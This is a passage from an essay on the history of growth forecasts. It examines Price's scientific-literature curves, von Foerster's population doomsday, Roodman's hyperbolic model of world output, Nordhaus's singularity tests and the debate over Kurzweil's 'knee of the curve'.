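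Unlike an exponential, an S-curve has one date that stands out, its halfway point. If Price was right, a doubling could be special because it was among the last. Universities, budgets and careers had adapted to constant expansion, and its end would force scientists into what he called a "new and yet unspecified way of life". Such a doubling would stand out because growth was slowing, which is nearly the reverse of a technological singularity.

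The limit is also hard to detect from the growth curve. At a thousandth of its ceiling, a logistic curve lies only 0.1 per cent below the pure exponential, too little to notice in counts of journals. Price learned that a ceiling existed by comparing the number of scientists with the population and the cost of research with national income. His forecast was therefore consistent with the historical argument's modest conclusion that the growth record alone does not make any doubling special, but it challenged the further premise that the next doubling meets no limit.

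Price also did not think a quiet levelling-off was certain. His reviewer listed other possibilities from the book: growth might swing wildly near the ceiling, as mineral production had done, or conditions might change and start a new curve from the old ceiling. Price's example of a new curve was the founding of universities at the end of the Middle Ages.

### Did the growth stop?

Goodstein argued in 1994 that the exponential growth of science had ended about a quarter of a century earlier. His main evidence was the number of physics PhDs that American universities awarded each year. It rose from about 10 in 1900 to 100 in 1930 and 1,000 in 1970, and then "stopped cold". If the trend had continued, they would have awarded about 10,000 a year by the 1990s, but the number had stayed near 1,000.

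This is a striking failure of a trend that had lasted a century, and it happened within Price's forecast period for the leading countries, but it concerns one subject in one country. Goodstein wrote that all other measures tended to agree, but the comparison of journals he used as support mixes two different counts. He said Price's line pointed to a million journals by 2000, whereas only about 40,000 existed. The million would include every journal ever founded, while the 40,000 were those still being published. Price had remarked that many journals stop after an issue or two, and he used 30,000 as an example of the number still being published in 1965. If that was about right, two more doublings would have produced 120,000 by 1995, so journals fell short by a factor of about three rather than 25.

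By contrast, the sociologists Baker and Powell (2024), in *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year*, call Price's prediction of a slowdown perhaps "the most stunningly incorrect forecast in the study of science". They report that the number of scientific articles has doubled every 10 to 15 years since 1900 and has grown by 8 to 9 per cent a year since 1980. In their view, Price missed the worldwide expansion of higher education. More than two-fifths of people aged 19 to 23 are now enrolled, student fees help to pay the academics who teach them, and those academics produce 80 to 90 per cent of published papers.

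Their 8 to 9 per cent may be too high. They also write that papers with authors in more than one country rose from just over 7,000 in 1980, about 2 per cent of all papers, to 440,000 in 2010, or 22 per cent. This implies that the total rose from about 350,000 to 2 million, or about 6 per cent a year. *Growth of global science* (2026) gives a similar rate for papers in the Web of Science, a large index of journals, which grew by 5.5 per cent a year from 2000 to 2021. Even that may partly reflect growth in the index's coverage.

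The number of researchers seems to have grown more slowly than the number of papers. Gastfriend found that the number of PhDs doubled about every 18 years after 1961. *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026), the most recent count, covers a single field and reports that the number of people writing astronomy papers grew by 4.3 per cent a year between 1975 and 2025.

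| Source | Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and Powell | Papers, world | since 1980 | 8 to 9% | 8 to 9 years |
| *Growth of global science* | Papers in the Web of Science | 2000 to 2021 | 5.5% | 13 years |
| *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* | Astronomy authors, world | 1975 to 2025 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Gastfriend | PhDs, five countries | since 1961 | about 4% | 18 years |
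| Goodstein | Physics PhDs, United States | 1970 to 1994 | about 0 | none |

The number of papers still doubles within Price's range of 10 to 15 years, six decades after he suggested the growth was about to stop. The numbers of PhDs and astronomers double a little more slowly. If Price forecast a worldwide halt by the 1990s, he was wrong.

But it isn't clear that he did. In the 1963 book, as quoted by Pendlebury, he called it only "just possible" that science was leaving its adolescence. He was more definite in his 1965 paper, but there he confined saturation to the most developed countries and expected growth in developing countries to let world science "continue its habitual doubling rate". That is close to what happened. In Gastfriend's data, the number of American PhDs grew exponentially until 1971 and then began to level off, and from the 1980s growth in China offset the slowdown. The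 Philippines and Indonesia were among the countries where the number of astronomy authors grew fastest between 2015 and 2025. Baker and Powell's criticism applies much better to the book's gloomier passages than to the 1965 paper.

The study of determinants had already followed the same pattern on a small scale, levelling off while mathematics and physics kept growing. Attendance at the main American neuroscience meeting also doubled in about ten years and then slowed. Many S-curves that start at different times can add up to something close to an exponential, as long as new fields and new countries keep joining. But the supply of new countries is limited, and Price's century does not end until 2063. Price was right that the number of scientists cannot grow faster than the population forever.

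### Papers and knowledge

Everything so far concerns the amount of scientific activity. Price counted every paper equally, and he warned at the start that it is much easier to make a measurement than to know what one has measured.

Gastfriend considers the objection that standards have fallen. He supposes that two-thirds of published findings were replicable in 1900 and only one-third a century later. The number of papers doubled about seven times in that century, and halving the replicable share cancels one doubling, so the number of good papers would still have doubled about six times.

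The loss is much larger if the share of good scientists keeps falling as science grows. The New York Review of Books reported Price's estimate that the number of good scientists grows only as the square root of the total number of scientists. If so, seven doublings of science as a whole would produce only three and a half doublings of good science. A country would need nine times as many scientists to triple the number of good ones. Price also thought costs rise as the square of the number of scientists, so that tripling would multiply costs by 81.

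Gastfriend also grants that discoveries are getting harder to make, which economists have since tried to measure. He replies that each advance now reaches many more scientists who can build on it. Baker and Powell give an example where the volume of research may have helped. Within six months of the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists had published 23,000 studies of the virus. These contributed to the rapid development of vaccines, though it is unclear how many of them made a difference.

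More papers probably mean more knowledge, but there is no good reason to think that twice as many papers mean twice as much knowledge. In 1965 Price suggested a logarithmic scale. He wrote that for an author, going from the 100th paper to the 200th is about as big a step as going from the first to the second. If the same were true of science as a whole, each doubling of the literature would add the same amount to what science achieves. The bolder form of the historical argument needs an assumption of this kind. But Price offered the scale as a conjecture, based on the careers of authors and the sizes of fields, and he had no independent measure of knowledge to test it against.

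Price's own data suggest that the effects of different doublings were far from equal. He found that sudden advances by individuals made no significant difference to the number of papers. The growth in physics papers was closest to exponential between 1920 and 1937, and in the middle of those years Heisenberg, Schrödinger and a few others created quantum mechanics. That doubling is arguably the most important in the history of physics, but it does not stand out in a count of papers.

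## Evidence that the doubling time has not been constant, from 1960

Price's counts of journals go back three centuries, but estimates of world population and output go back ten thousand years or more. These estimates are rough, but they show that the doubling time was far from constant. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) found that the world economy produced twice as much in 2019 as in 2000, and supposed that the earliest doublings must have taken millennia.

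A falling doubling time is a serious problem for the historical argument, whose first premise is that the doubling time stayed constant through many doublings. The problem is worse if the doubling time shrank smoothly, by a rule that still holds, because the record then implies a date for a singularity. If it instead fell in one or two jumps, each with its own causes, the record implies no date, and growth may have been fairly steady between the jumps.

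### Von Foerster's doomsday

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois who had performed magic in his youth and still liked to surprise an audience. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of world population, dated from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted one formula to all of them. If N is the number of people and τ (tau) is the number of years left before a certain date, the formula is

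N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

The best-fitting date was 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. On that date τ is zero and N is infinite. The estimates typically lay within about 7 per cent of the curve.

The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and the paper's full title included the date Friday, 13 November 2026. According to UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an article from the university's alumni association, this was von Foerster's birthday and the formula was tongue-in-cheek. The exact day was certainly a joke, since the margin of error was eleven years wide, but the curve fitted the estimates well and the paper gave a reason for its shape.

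Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers follow an S-curve. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that creatures able to communicate can form coalitions and play against nature as a team, so a larger population might grow faster per head than a smaller one. They cited the growth of cities and mass communication as signs that people form such coalitions.

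Under their formula, the population at any date doubles in about half the time that remains before doomsday. The table gives this doubling time for four dates. The paper claimed that Charlemagne, Elizabeth I and Napoleon (represented here by the years 800, 1600 and 1810) could each have predicted doomsday from the evidence of their own time. The last column gives the paper's estimate of how far off their predictions might have been.

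| Observer | Years left until 2026.87 | Time the next doubling would take | Possible error in the predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlemagne, 800 | 1,227 | about 620 years | 300 years |
| Elizabeth I, 1600 | 427 | about 215 years | 110 years |
| Napoleon, 1810 | 217 | about 110 years | 30 years |
| Von Foerster, 1960 | 67 | about 34 years | 10 years |

In Kelly's story about Benjamin Franklin, the later someone draws the chart, the later the singularity appears. On von Foerster's curve, all four observers would have predicted roughly the same date, the later ones more precisely. However, this test is weaker than it looks, because the three rulers had no figures for world population. The estimates for their times come from much later scholars.

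The world's population kept up with the formula for a few decades. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, noted that in 1994, about halfway between the paper's publication and its doomsday, the population was slightly above the formula's prediction. But the growth rate had already peaked, at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 according to Roodman, and then fell by half. The formula required a rate of 3 per cent by 1994 and a rising rate after that. It gives about 205 billion people for the beginning of 2026, when the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

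Von Foerster and colleagues had recommended a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the average family to a little over two children. They expected it to be extraordinarily hard to build. In most of the world women now have fewer children, usually without any such mechanism.

### From people to ideas to more people

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built on work by the demographer Ronald Lee to give a fuller explanation of why population growth might speed up. He tested it on population estimates going back a million years.

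Suppose each person has the same small chance of coming up with a useful idea, such as a better way to grow wheat. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas a year. An idea isn't used up when somebody uses it, so a single discovery can raise the harvest of everyone who hears of it. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence. A larger harvest left nobody much richer and mostly fed more children, who grew up and had ideas of their own.

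If P is the population, this reasoning makes technology improve at a percentage rate proportional to P. Population keeps pace with the food that technology can provide, so it also grows at a rate proportional to P:

dP/dt = s · P²

Here s is a constant. When the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. This is almost exactly von Foerster's curve, though Kremer derived it from ideas, where von Foerster had used coalitions.

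Any link in the loop could fail. Ideas might become harder to find, or a richer society might stop using extra output to raise more children. Kremer knew that the second had happened. His simple model fitted the estimates until a century or two ago, and he extended it to allow for families getting smaller as incomes rise.

Standard growth theory leaves out the loop. In the economist Robert Solow's model from the 1950s, technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model, and the economy settles into steady growth. Roodman observes that Solow in effect assumed the constant growth. The assumption matches the past century of growth in industrial countries, but citing such a model as evidence that the doubling time must be constant is circular.

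Roodman illustrates what happens without the assumption. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to add one unit to each stock. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can now add 4 units to each stock, raising each from 2 to 6 and output to 6 · 6 = 36. After one more generation, each stock is 42 and output is 1,764. Output grows 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold, although people invest the same share of it each time.

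### How quickly the doubling time shrinks

All these models are versions of one equation. If y is the size of the population or of the economy,

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

The percentage growth rate is s · y^B, so B measures how strongly size speeds up growth. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is 1, as in Kremer's simple model, the growth rate is proportional to size. Roodman's toy economy, with its steps made very small, has a B of 0.5. For any B above 0, growth is hyperbolic, meaning it would reach infinity at a finite date.

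Solving the equation from the level y to the level 2y gives the current doubling time, D:

D = (1 − 2^(−B)) / (B · s · y^B)

Putting 2y in place of y multiplies D by 2^(−B), so each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. The time left until infinity is the sum of all the doublings still to come:

D + 2^(−B) · D + 2^(−2B) · D + ... = D / (1 − 2^(−B))

The table shows the result for an economy whose next doubling will take 20 years.

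| B | Each doubling takes this share of the time of the last | Time left until infinity | Time left if D is 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | no limit | no limit |
| 0.1 | 93% | 14.9 D | 299 years |
| 0.55 | 68% | 3.2 D | 63 years |
| 1 | 50% | 2 D | 40 years |

When B = 1, the doubling times add up to 20 + 10 + 5 + ... = 40 years. Even a small positive B eventually produces a singularity, but its date is very sensitive to B when B is small. A historian who could not tell whether B was 0.1 or 0 would not know whether the model's singularity was three centuries away or did not exist.

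On a hyperbolic curve with B at 0.55, infinity is always 3.2 times the current doubling time away, whether that doubling time is a thousand years or ten. People who measured time only relative to their current doubling time could not work out their date from the curve, just as they could not on an exponential. In calendar years, though, an observer when the doubling time is a thousand years expects infinity in 3,200 years, while a later observer when it is ten years expects it in 32, and both predict the same year.

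### Roodman's fit to ten thousand years of output

Roodman, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, fitted an equation of this kind to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He preferred output to population because he thought it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each) and ends at about $74 trillion in 2019. He estimated B at about 0.55.

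Earlier authors had mostly drawn a smooth curve through the points. Roodman added chance, so that a plague or a war could shrink the economy and affect its later growth. In one of his simulated histories the economy exploded by 3000 BCE, and in others it had not done so by 5000 CE. Starting from the output of 2019, the fitted model gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way, and practically no chance that it would never come, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible but not inevitable.

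When started from 10,000 BCE, however, the same model gave a median date of 1527. The actual course of history was well within the range of the simulations, but a Stone Age forecaster with the right equation could easily have been wrong by many centuries.

Roodman did not believe output would become infinite. He pointed out that people take time to adopt innovations, which is enough to keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. When he added depletable natural resources to his model, output collapsed instead of exploding. He took the infinity as a sign that the system is unstable, much as Johansen and Sornette had taken it as a sign of a coming change of regime.

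He also tested how well the model predicted each point from the earlier ones. Given the data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than in 95 per cent of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high, and the four since 1990 were all low. The smooth rule therefore understates output in the nineteenth century and overstates it in the recent past. By the formulas above, an economy 28 years from infinity with a B of 0.55 takes about nine years to double and is growing by about 6.5 per cent a year at the start of that doubling. Output should have been growing that fast in 2019, but over the previous two decades it had grown by less than 4 per cent a year.

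Felten claimed, in his blog post objecting to the word "singularity", that almost nothing grows super-exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the world economy has done so over the long run. Felten may be right about most things that people measure, such as bank accounts and bacteria, but Christiano needs only one exception, and many singularity forecasts are about economic output. Christiano is clearly right at least that growth became much faster between the Stone Age and the twentieth century.

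### Why the fit fails after about 1960

In a popular account of how the acceleration ended, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the singularity had been cancelled. He plotted the world economy's doubling time against the number of years before 2020, with logarithmic scales on both axes. Until about 1960, the points lay close to a straight line, which implied that the doubling time would approach zero in the early twenty-first century. After that they left the line, because the doubling time had stopped falling.

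One reader objected that Alexander had arbitrarily chosen 2020 as the reference year. With 2050 or 2100 instead, the most recent points moved closer together and a straight line could pass near all of them. The reader also complained that Alexander had left out some inconvenient points, including those from periods when output fell.

The objection about the reference year is a good one. On a hyperbolic curve, the doubling time is proportional to the time left until the curve reaches infinity, so the plot is straight only if the reference year is the year it gets there. If an economy followed Roodman's curve perfectly towards 2047, its doubling time would be about 40 years in 1920, 12 in 2010 and 9 in 2019. Plotted against years before 2020, the last few points would flatten out as if the acceleration had stopped, even though it had continued. The chart that Kelly borrowed from Kurzweil had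 a similar fault.

Alexander replied with a plot of Christiano's that had the size of the economy on the horizontal axis instead of the date. Such a plot needs no reference year, because under hyperbolic growth the doubling time falls by the same percentage every time the economy doubles. Alexander said the plot showed the same pattern. Roodman's test didn't depend on Alexander's reference year either, and it also found growth after 1990 too slow. The slowdown relative to the curve is therefore real, although 1960 is only an approximate date for it. The level of population stayed on von Foerster's schedule for three more decades.

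Alexander's explanation is that higher output stopped leading to a proportional increase in population. People can only have children so fast, so once technology improved quickly enough, population could not keep up and incomes rose. Later, people chose to have fewer children than they could afford. Machines took over much of the work that extra people would have done, but Alexander noted that "tractors can't invent things". He added that AI might one day do that inventing.

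The timing supports Alexander only roughly. Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that output per head in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, so the acceleration in those countries ended long before 1960. Alexander himself put the end of Britain's hyperbolic growth at around 1900. World output could keep accelerating for longer because world population growth was still speeding up and more countries were industrialising.

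*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, an essay by a colleague of Roodman's, explains both patterns with a single theory. The essay favours models in which each new idea takes more effort to find than the last. In such a model, exponential population growth produces only exponential economic growth, which fits the fact that the growth rate has not risen since 1880. If extra output also leads to extra people, the same model produces super-exponential growth.

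The growth in the number of scientists, which Price studied, gives some support to the idea that discoveries have become harder. Since the 1960s the number of scientists has grown much faster than the population. If each new scientist had added as much as the last, growth in the leading economies should have sped up, but it has not.

### The dispute over the early data

The evidence for a smooth acceleration before 1500 is very thin. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) tested what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for it. As far as he could tell, all of Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

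Such figures can't show that growth accelerated if their author derived them from an assumption about how population grows. Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data that economists had not used, and found them at least weakly in tension with the hypothesis. He doubted Kremer's mechanism too, because some reading on the history of agriculture led him to think that the model overstated innovation's role in early growth, much of which probably came from clearing land and spreading existing crops and animals.

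He proposed instead that the growth rate rose once, in the centuries around the industrial revolution, as one kind of economy replaced another. A farming economy depended on plants and animals for nearly all its energy, moved goods at the speed of wind or horses, and had hardly any organised research. If several of these conditions changed together, growth could have moved from one rate to another without being part of a longer trend. The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a version with several such jumps.

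Christiano criticised this in a comment on Garfinkel's post. He accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were unreliable, and that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of AD 1 would be enough to change the conclusion. But he thought that a series of separate exponentials, which has more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating curve, should have fitted the data better than it did. The fit was especially poor after 1500, when the data are best and growth rose for most of the period, though Christiano conceded that the stagnation of recent decades counts against continuous acceleration. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same as continuous acceleration, and that the arrival of American potatoes and maize in the Old World had given population a push that might not happen again.

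A calculation by Christiano shows how much the case for early acceleration depends on a few uncertain population estimates. If the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by about 13,000. Roodman's 4 million people in 10,000 BCE would have become more than 50 billion by the time of Christ, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But if the population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same reasoning gives a hundredfold increase, to 400 million people, which is much less absurd. A modest error in the figure for AD 1 would therefore remove most of the evidence for acceleration before 1500.

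Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested whether B = 1, meaning that the growth rate is proportional to size, when a singularity depends on whether B is above 0. Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 would already contradict Kremer's exact claim that B = 1. He suggested retitling the post as a question about whether Kremer was wrong.

This is logically correct, but it helps Roodman less than it seems to. When Garfinkel fitted the equation to population estimates up to 1700, the plausible values of B ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's 1, but it includes both 0, which is exponential growth, and values not far below Roodman's. So even if one trusts the data from before 1700, which Garfinkel did not, they cannot show whether the doubling time was shrinking.

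The two ended up closer than their papers' titles suggest. Roodman found separate jumps quite plausible, since his own model had failed to predict the nineteenth century, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all such jumps are in the past. Garfinkel did not deny that growth had risen a great deal. They still dispute whether the industrial revolution was one stretch of a long acceleration or an event with its own causes, and the data are probably too poor to decide it.

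### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus asked what else in the economy should be changing if a singularity were near, rather than extending the growth curve. He defined a singularity as the point at which the economy grows by more than 20 per cent a year, doubling in less than four years.

Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard calculation fell by 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. This alone need not speed up economic growth, because computing can't replace goods such as food. The effect depends on how easily cheap information can replace other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, buyers switch to the cheaper input so readily that its share of total spending rises as its price falls. If it is below 1, the share shrinks, and the slowest-growing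 inputs eventually determine the economy's growth rate.

In one of his simulations, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10 per cent more effective every year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Economic growth goes off the chart after about 70 years. The growth rate keeps rising but never becomes infinite, so this is not a mathematical singularity. The effectiveness of capital doubles about every seven years throughout, while the doubling time of output shrinks. Steady doublings in computing could therefore look the same from every date, as claimed in the historical argument, and still come to matter much more.

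Nordhaus first tested consumer demand by comparing prices and spending for 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to shrink slightly as a share of spending, which slowed overall growth by about 0.1 per cent a year. Information products were a partial exception, since their share rose, but the statistics for them showed no consistent pattern.

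He then applied six tests to production, using American data up to 2014 or 2015.

| What should happen if a singularity is near | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Close to 1, and impossible to distinguish from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of national income | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
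| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a rising share of all capital | Rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Productivity speeds up outside the information industries | No broad increase | Negative |

The last test addresses a complaint from Silicon Valley that official statistics miss the benefits of digital products. If computers were improving faster than the statistics indicated, productivity should have risen without explanation in the industries that use them, but Nordhaus did not find such a rise.

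The dates in the two positive results are poorly supported. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. Nordhaus extended the recent trend in capital's share in a straight line, which reached 80 per cent in about 2100. He called such projections primitive. The trend covered only about fifteen years, and housing or measurement error may account for part of the rise.

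An earlier version of the paper, from 2015, used slightly different tests and had a similar outcome. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about that version, counted four of the six predictions as rejected. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the results, one commenter accepted them as evidence against an early singularity but thought they were based on a small amount of short-term data and a highly opinionated model. Another commenter did not think the model was more trustworthy than Roodman's.

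The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* monitors the six indicators from Nordhaus (2021), the journal version of his paper. It applies fixed rules to decide whether each indicator shows signs of a take-off and how strong those signs are. The lab warns that a positive reading would be consistent with explosive growth driven by AI but would not prove that it was coming. Nordhaus's own figures stop before the recent wave of AI, so his negative results describe the economy of the early 2010s.

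### Where the doubling time has been constant

Whether the first premise of the historical argument holds depends on the quantity and the period.

| Quantity | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World population | AD 1 to 1968 | Fell from many centuries to about 33 years |
| World population | Since 1968 | Rose to about 65 years |
| World output | 10,000 BCE to about 1960 | Fell from millennia to decades, though perhaps not smoothly |
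| World output | Since about 1960 | No longer falling; 19 years from 2000 to 2019 |
| Output per head, United States | Since about 1870 | Roughly constant, at 30 to 40 years |
| Scientific papers | Since about 1700 | Roughly constant, at 10 to 15 years |

If Franklin had lived to chart world output in 1800, the date in Kelly's example, and had concluded that growth was about to become faster than ever, he would have been right. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than even a model of accelerating growth predicted. The historical argument therefore cannot be that growth has always been steady and that people who expected a change of pace were always wrong.

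The argument is stronger over a shorter period. Income per head in the richest countries has grown steadily since about 1870, and no doubling was unusually short or long. But at 30 to 40 years per doubling, 150 years contain only four or five doublings. The number of published scientific papers has grown steadily through many more doublings, about 20, but it isn't a measure of the economy, and economic growth was changing completely during much of that time.

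Forecasters who rely on the long acceleration are no better off, because their curve implied that the doubling time would keep falling after 1960, and it did not. They can reply that the acceleration has only paused, as it may have done before, but they then need a reason other than the old curve to expect it to resume.

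## The dispute between Kurzweil and his critics over the knee of the curve, from 1999

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil proposed a "law of accelerating returns", according to which technology speeds up its own development. He has been arguing with critics about it ever since. The critics were right that his curve has no turning point, though his best reply to them does not depend on one.

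### A law with a rising growth rate

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes two feedback loops. Each stage of progress supplies better tools for the next, as when engineers use this year's computers to design next year's. People also invest more in computing as it gets cheaper and more effective. A single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil expected another to take over each time. He counted Moore's law as the fifth such method in computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He thought it would end by 2019 without stopping the growth in computing power. Fisher and Severini describe the resulting pattern as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the last, which together make an exponential.

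Kurzweil put the loops into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. Let W be the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. He assumed that the power of computers is proportional to W, and that people add to W in proportion to the power of their computers. Then

dW/dt = k · W

and W grows exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, and more spending means faster learning, the equation becomes

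dW/dt = k · e^(ct) · W

The percentage growth rate is now k · e^(ct), which itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. He fitted a curve of this kind to the calculating machines of the twentieth century. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys,

log10 S = 6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The doubling times in the table follow from this formula.

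| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2 × 10^24 | 8 months |

On this curve the doubling time halves about every 57 years, so it shortens by about 12 per cent in a decade. The growth rate itself grows exponentially, with its own constant doubling time, so the historical argument applies to it just as it applies to simple exponential growth. Growth is always faster at later dates, but no date marks a break, and growth in 2045 is not much different from growth in 2035.

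Kurzweil also considered equations in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, but rejected them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. The choice of equation depended on how a network's value grows with its number of users. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that the value of a network of n users is proportional to n². Kurzweil thought this too high and preferred n · log n. If knowledge, W, grows at a rate proportional to W², it becomes infinite at a finite date, but if the rate is proportional to W · log W, it grows as a double exponential and stays finite.

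Kurzweil made a more dramatic claim about a different quantity, the "paradigm shift rate", his term for the overall pace of technical progress. He wrote that this pace doubles about every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, almost a thousand times as much as the twentieth. He seems to have counted each decade at the pace reached by its end, since smooth doubling gives just under 15,000 years. The claim has the same weakness as President Carter's remark about oil. The thousandfold ratio is ten doublings, so if the pace had always doubled every decade, a lecturer in 1901 could have promised the same for the twentieth century.

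Progress has no agreed unit, so the claim is hard to test precisely, but it implies changes large enough to check roughly. By 2025 the pace should have been nearly six times that of 2000. Kurzweil estimated that the whole twentieth century made about 25 years of progress at the pace of 2000, so 2025 alone should have brought almost a quarter as much change as the century that produced the aeroplane, antibiotics, nuclear weapons and the computer. AI advanced quickly that year, but very few people would say that 2025 brought that much change.

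### The moving knee

In a panel discussion, *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil said that exponential trends start so slowly that nothing seems to be happening, until they reach "the knee of the curve" and explode. He said, "We're now achieving that knee of the curve in a lot of different areas." His 2005 book also placed the explosive, transformative part of growth after the knee.

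Amit Patel, the programmer who had called exponentials "scale-free", objected that exponential curves do not have knees when he had read only to page 10 of the book. The apparent knee is always near the right-hand edge of the chart, so it always seems recent. The investor Steve Jurvetson said that if people wait five years and plot the curve again, the knee will have moved forward by five years.

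Suppose that a quantity doubles every year, that each chart is just tall enough for the latest value, and that a viewer sees the knee where the curve reaches an eighth of the chart's height. The knee is then always three doublings before the end of the chart. It falls in 2002 on a chart drawn in 2005, and in 2007 on a chart drawn in 2010. On the later chart, all the growth up to 2005 fits in the bottom 1/32 of the height and looks flat.

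If Kurzweil was describing only the appearance of the graph, his statement that many technologies were reaching the knee in 2002 was therefore true, but it would have been just as true in 1982 and so gave no information about 2002. He may instead have meant that these technologies were about to matter to ordinary people, which would be a substantial claim, but he needed evidence other than the graph to support it.

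### Kelly, Drum and the chart that stopped thirty years early

Kelly's essay in The Technium took the objection much further, though only one of its four arguments concerns curves. In another, Kelly argued that human minds might be unable to start a chain of ever-better machines, which needs a mind whose creation can in turn create something smarter. Some minds might be able to imagine another kind of intelligence but not build one, and others might build an equal but nothing much smarter. Kelly thought people were assuming, without evidence, that their own minds could start the chain.

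His argument about curves started from "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in Kurzweil's book. Each point is a major event in the history of life or technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall along a straight line towards the present.

The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that the points on Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month, which implied that inventions on the scale of the computer were now arriving about a week apart. Drum agreed with Kurzweil that truly intelligent machines were coming, but he asked why the singularity was still forty years away if the chart implied that it was imminent.

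Drum's extension prompted Kelly's remark about Benjamin Franklin's chart of 1800. Kelly then argued that changing to ordinary scales doesn't help, and later added Philip Winston's redrawn plots to support this. The last panel uses a logarithmic vertical scale, on which the same growth is a straight line with no steep part.

The argument about ordinary scales is sound. It uses pictures to show the symmetry of a constant doubling time, a point Patel and Jurvetson had already made. Winston didn't think it ruled out a singularity, because machines could still pass the level needed for intelligence, however steep or flat progress seemed at the time.

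Kelly's argument about Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" is not sound. He wrote that any graph with two logarithmic scales will show a singularity at time zero, and that exponential growth makes a straight line on such a graph. But if a quantity has always doubled every 20 years, the gap between doublings is 20 years, however long ago they happened. On Kurzweil's chart, those gaps would form a horizontal line that never approaches zero.

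The line on the chart slopes down because recent events are closer together than distant ones. One possible reason is how the events were chosen. Someone who picks events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago will find gaps of 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which make a perfectly straight line heading for the present. A logarithmic time scale encourages this choice because it gives the last century as much room as the nine before it. People also remember the recent past in more detail. Franklin would have chosen and remembered events the same way in 1800, so his line would have headed for 1800.

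The other possibility is that events really did speed up. Suppose that growth was hyperbolic, with the gap between major events always a tenth of the time remaining until 2005. The gaps would have been about 30 years in 1700 and about 20 years in 1800. Franklin's line would have flattened out near 20 years instead of falling towards zero, so his chart would not have pointed to a singularity. Kelly's imagined chart of 1800 could therefore show a singularity only if the choice of events produced the line. In that case the chart is no evidence about growth of any kind, including the steady exponential growth that Kelly wanted to find in it.

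Drum's post in Washington Monthly includes an emailed answer from Kurzweil, who said that nobody can validly extend a line like the one on his chart, because a logarithmic scale of time before the present has no room for the future. He said people could extend a trend only if it is exponential on an ordinary time scale, and only after they have checked that no limit will stop it. He had meant the chart only to show that change had accelerated in the past.

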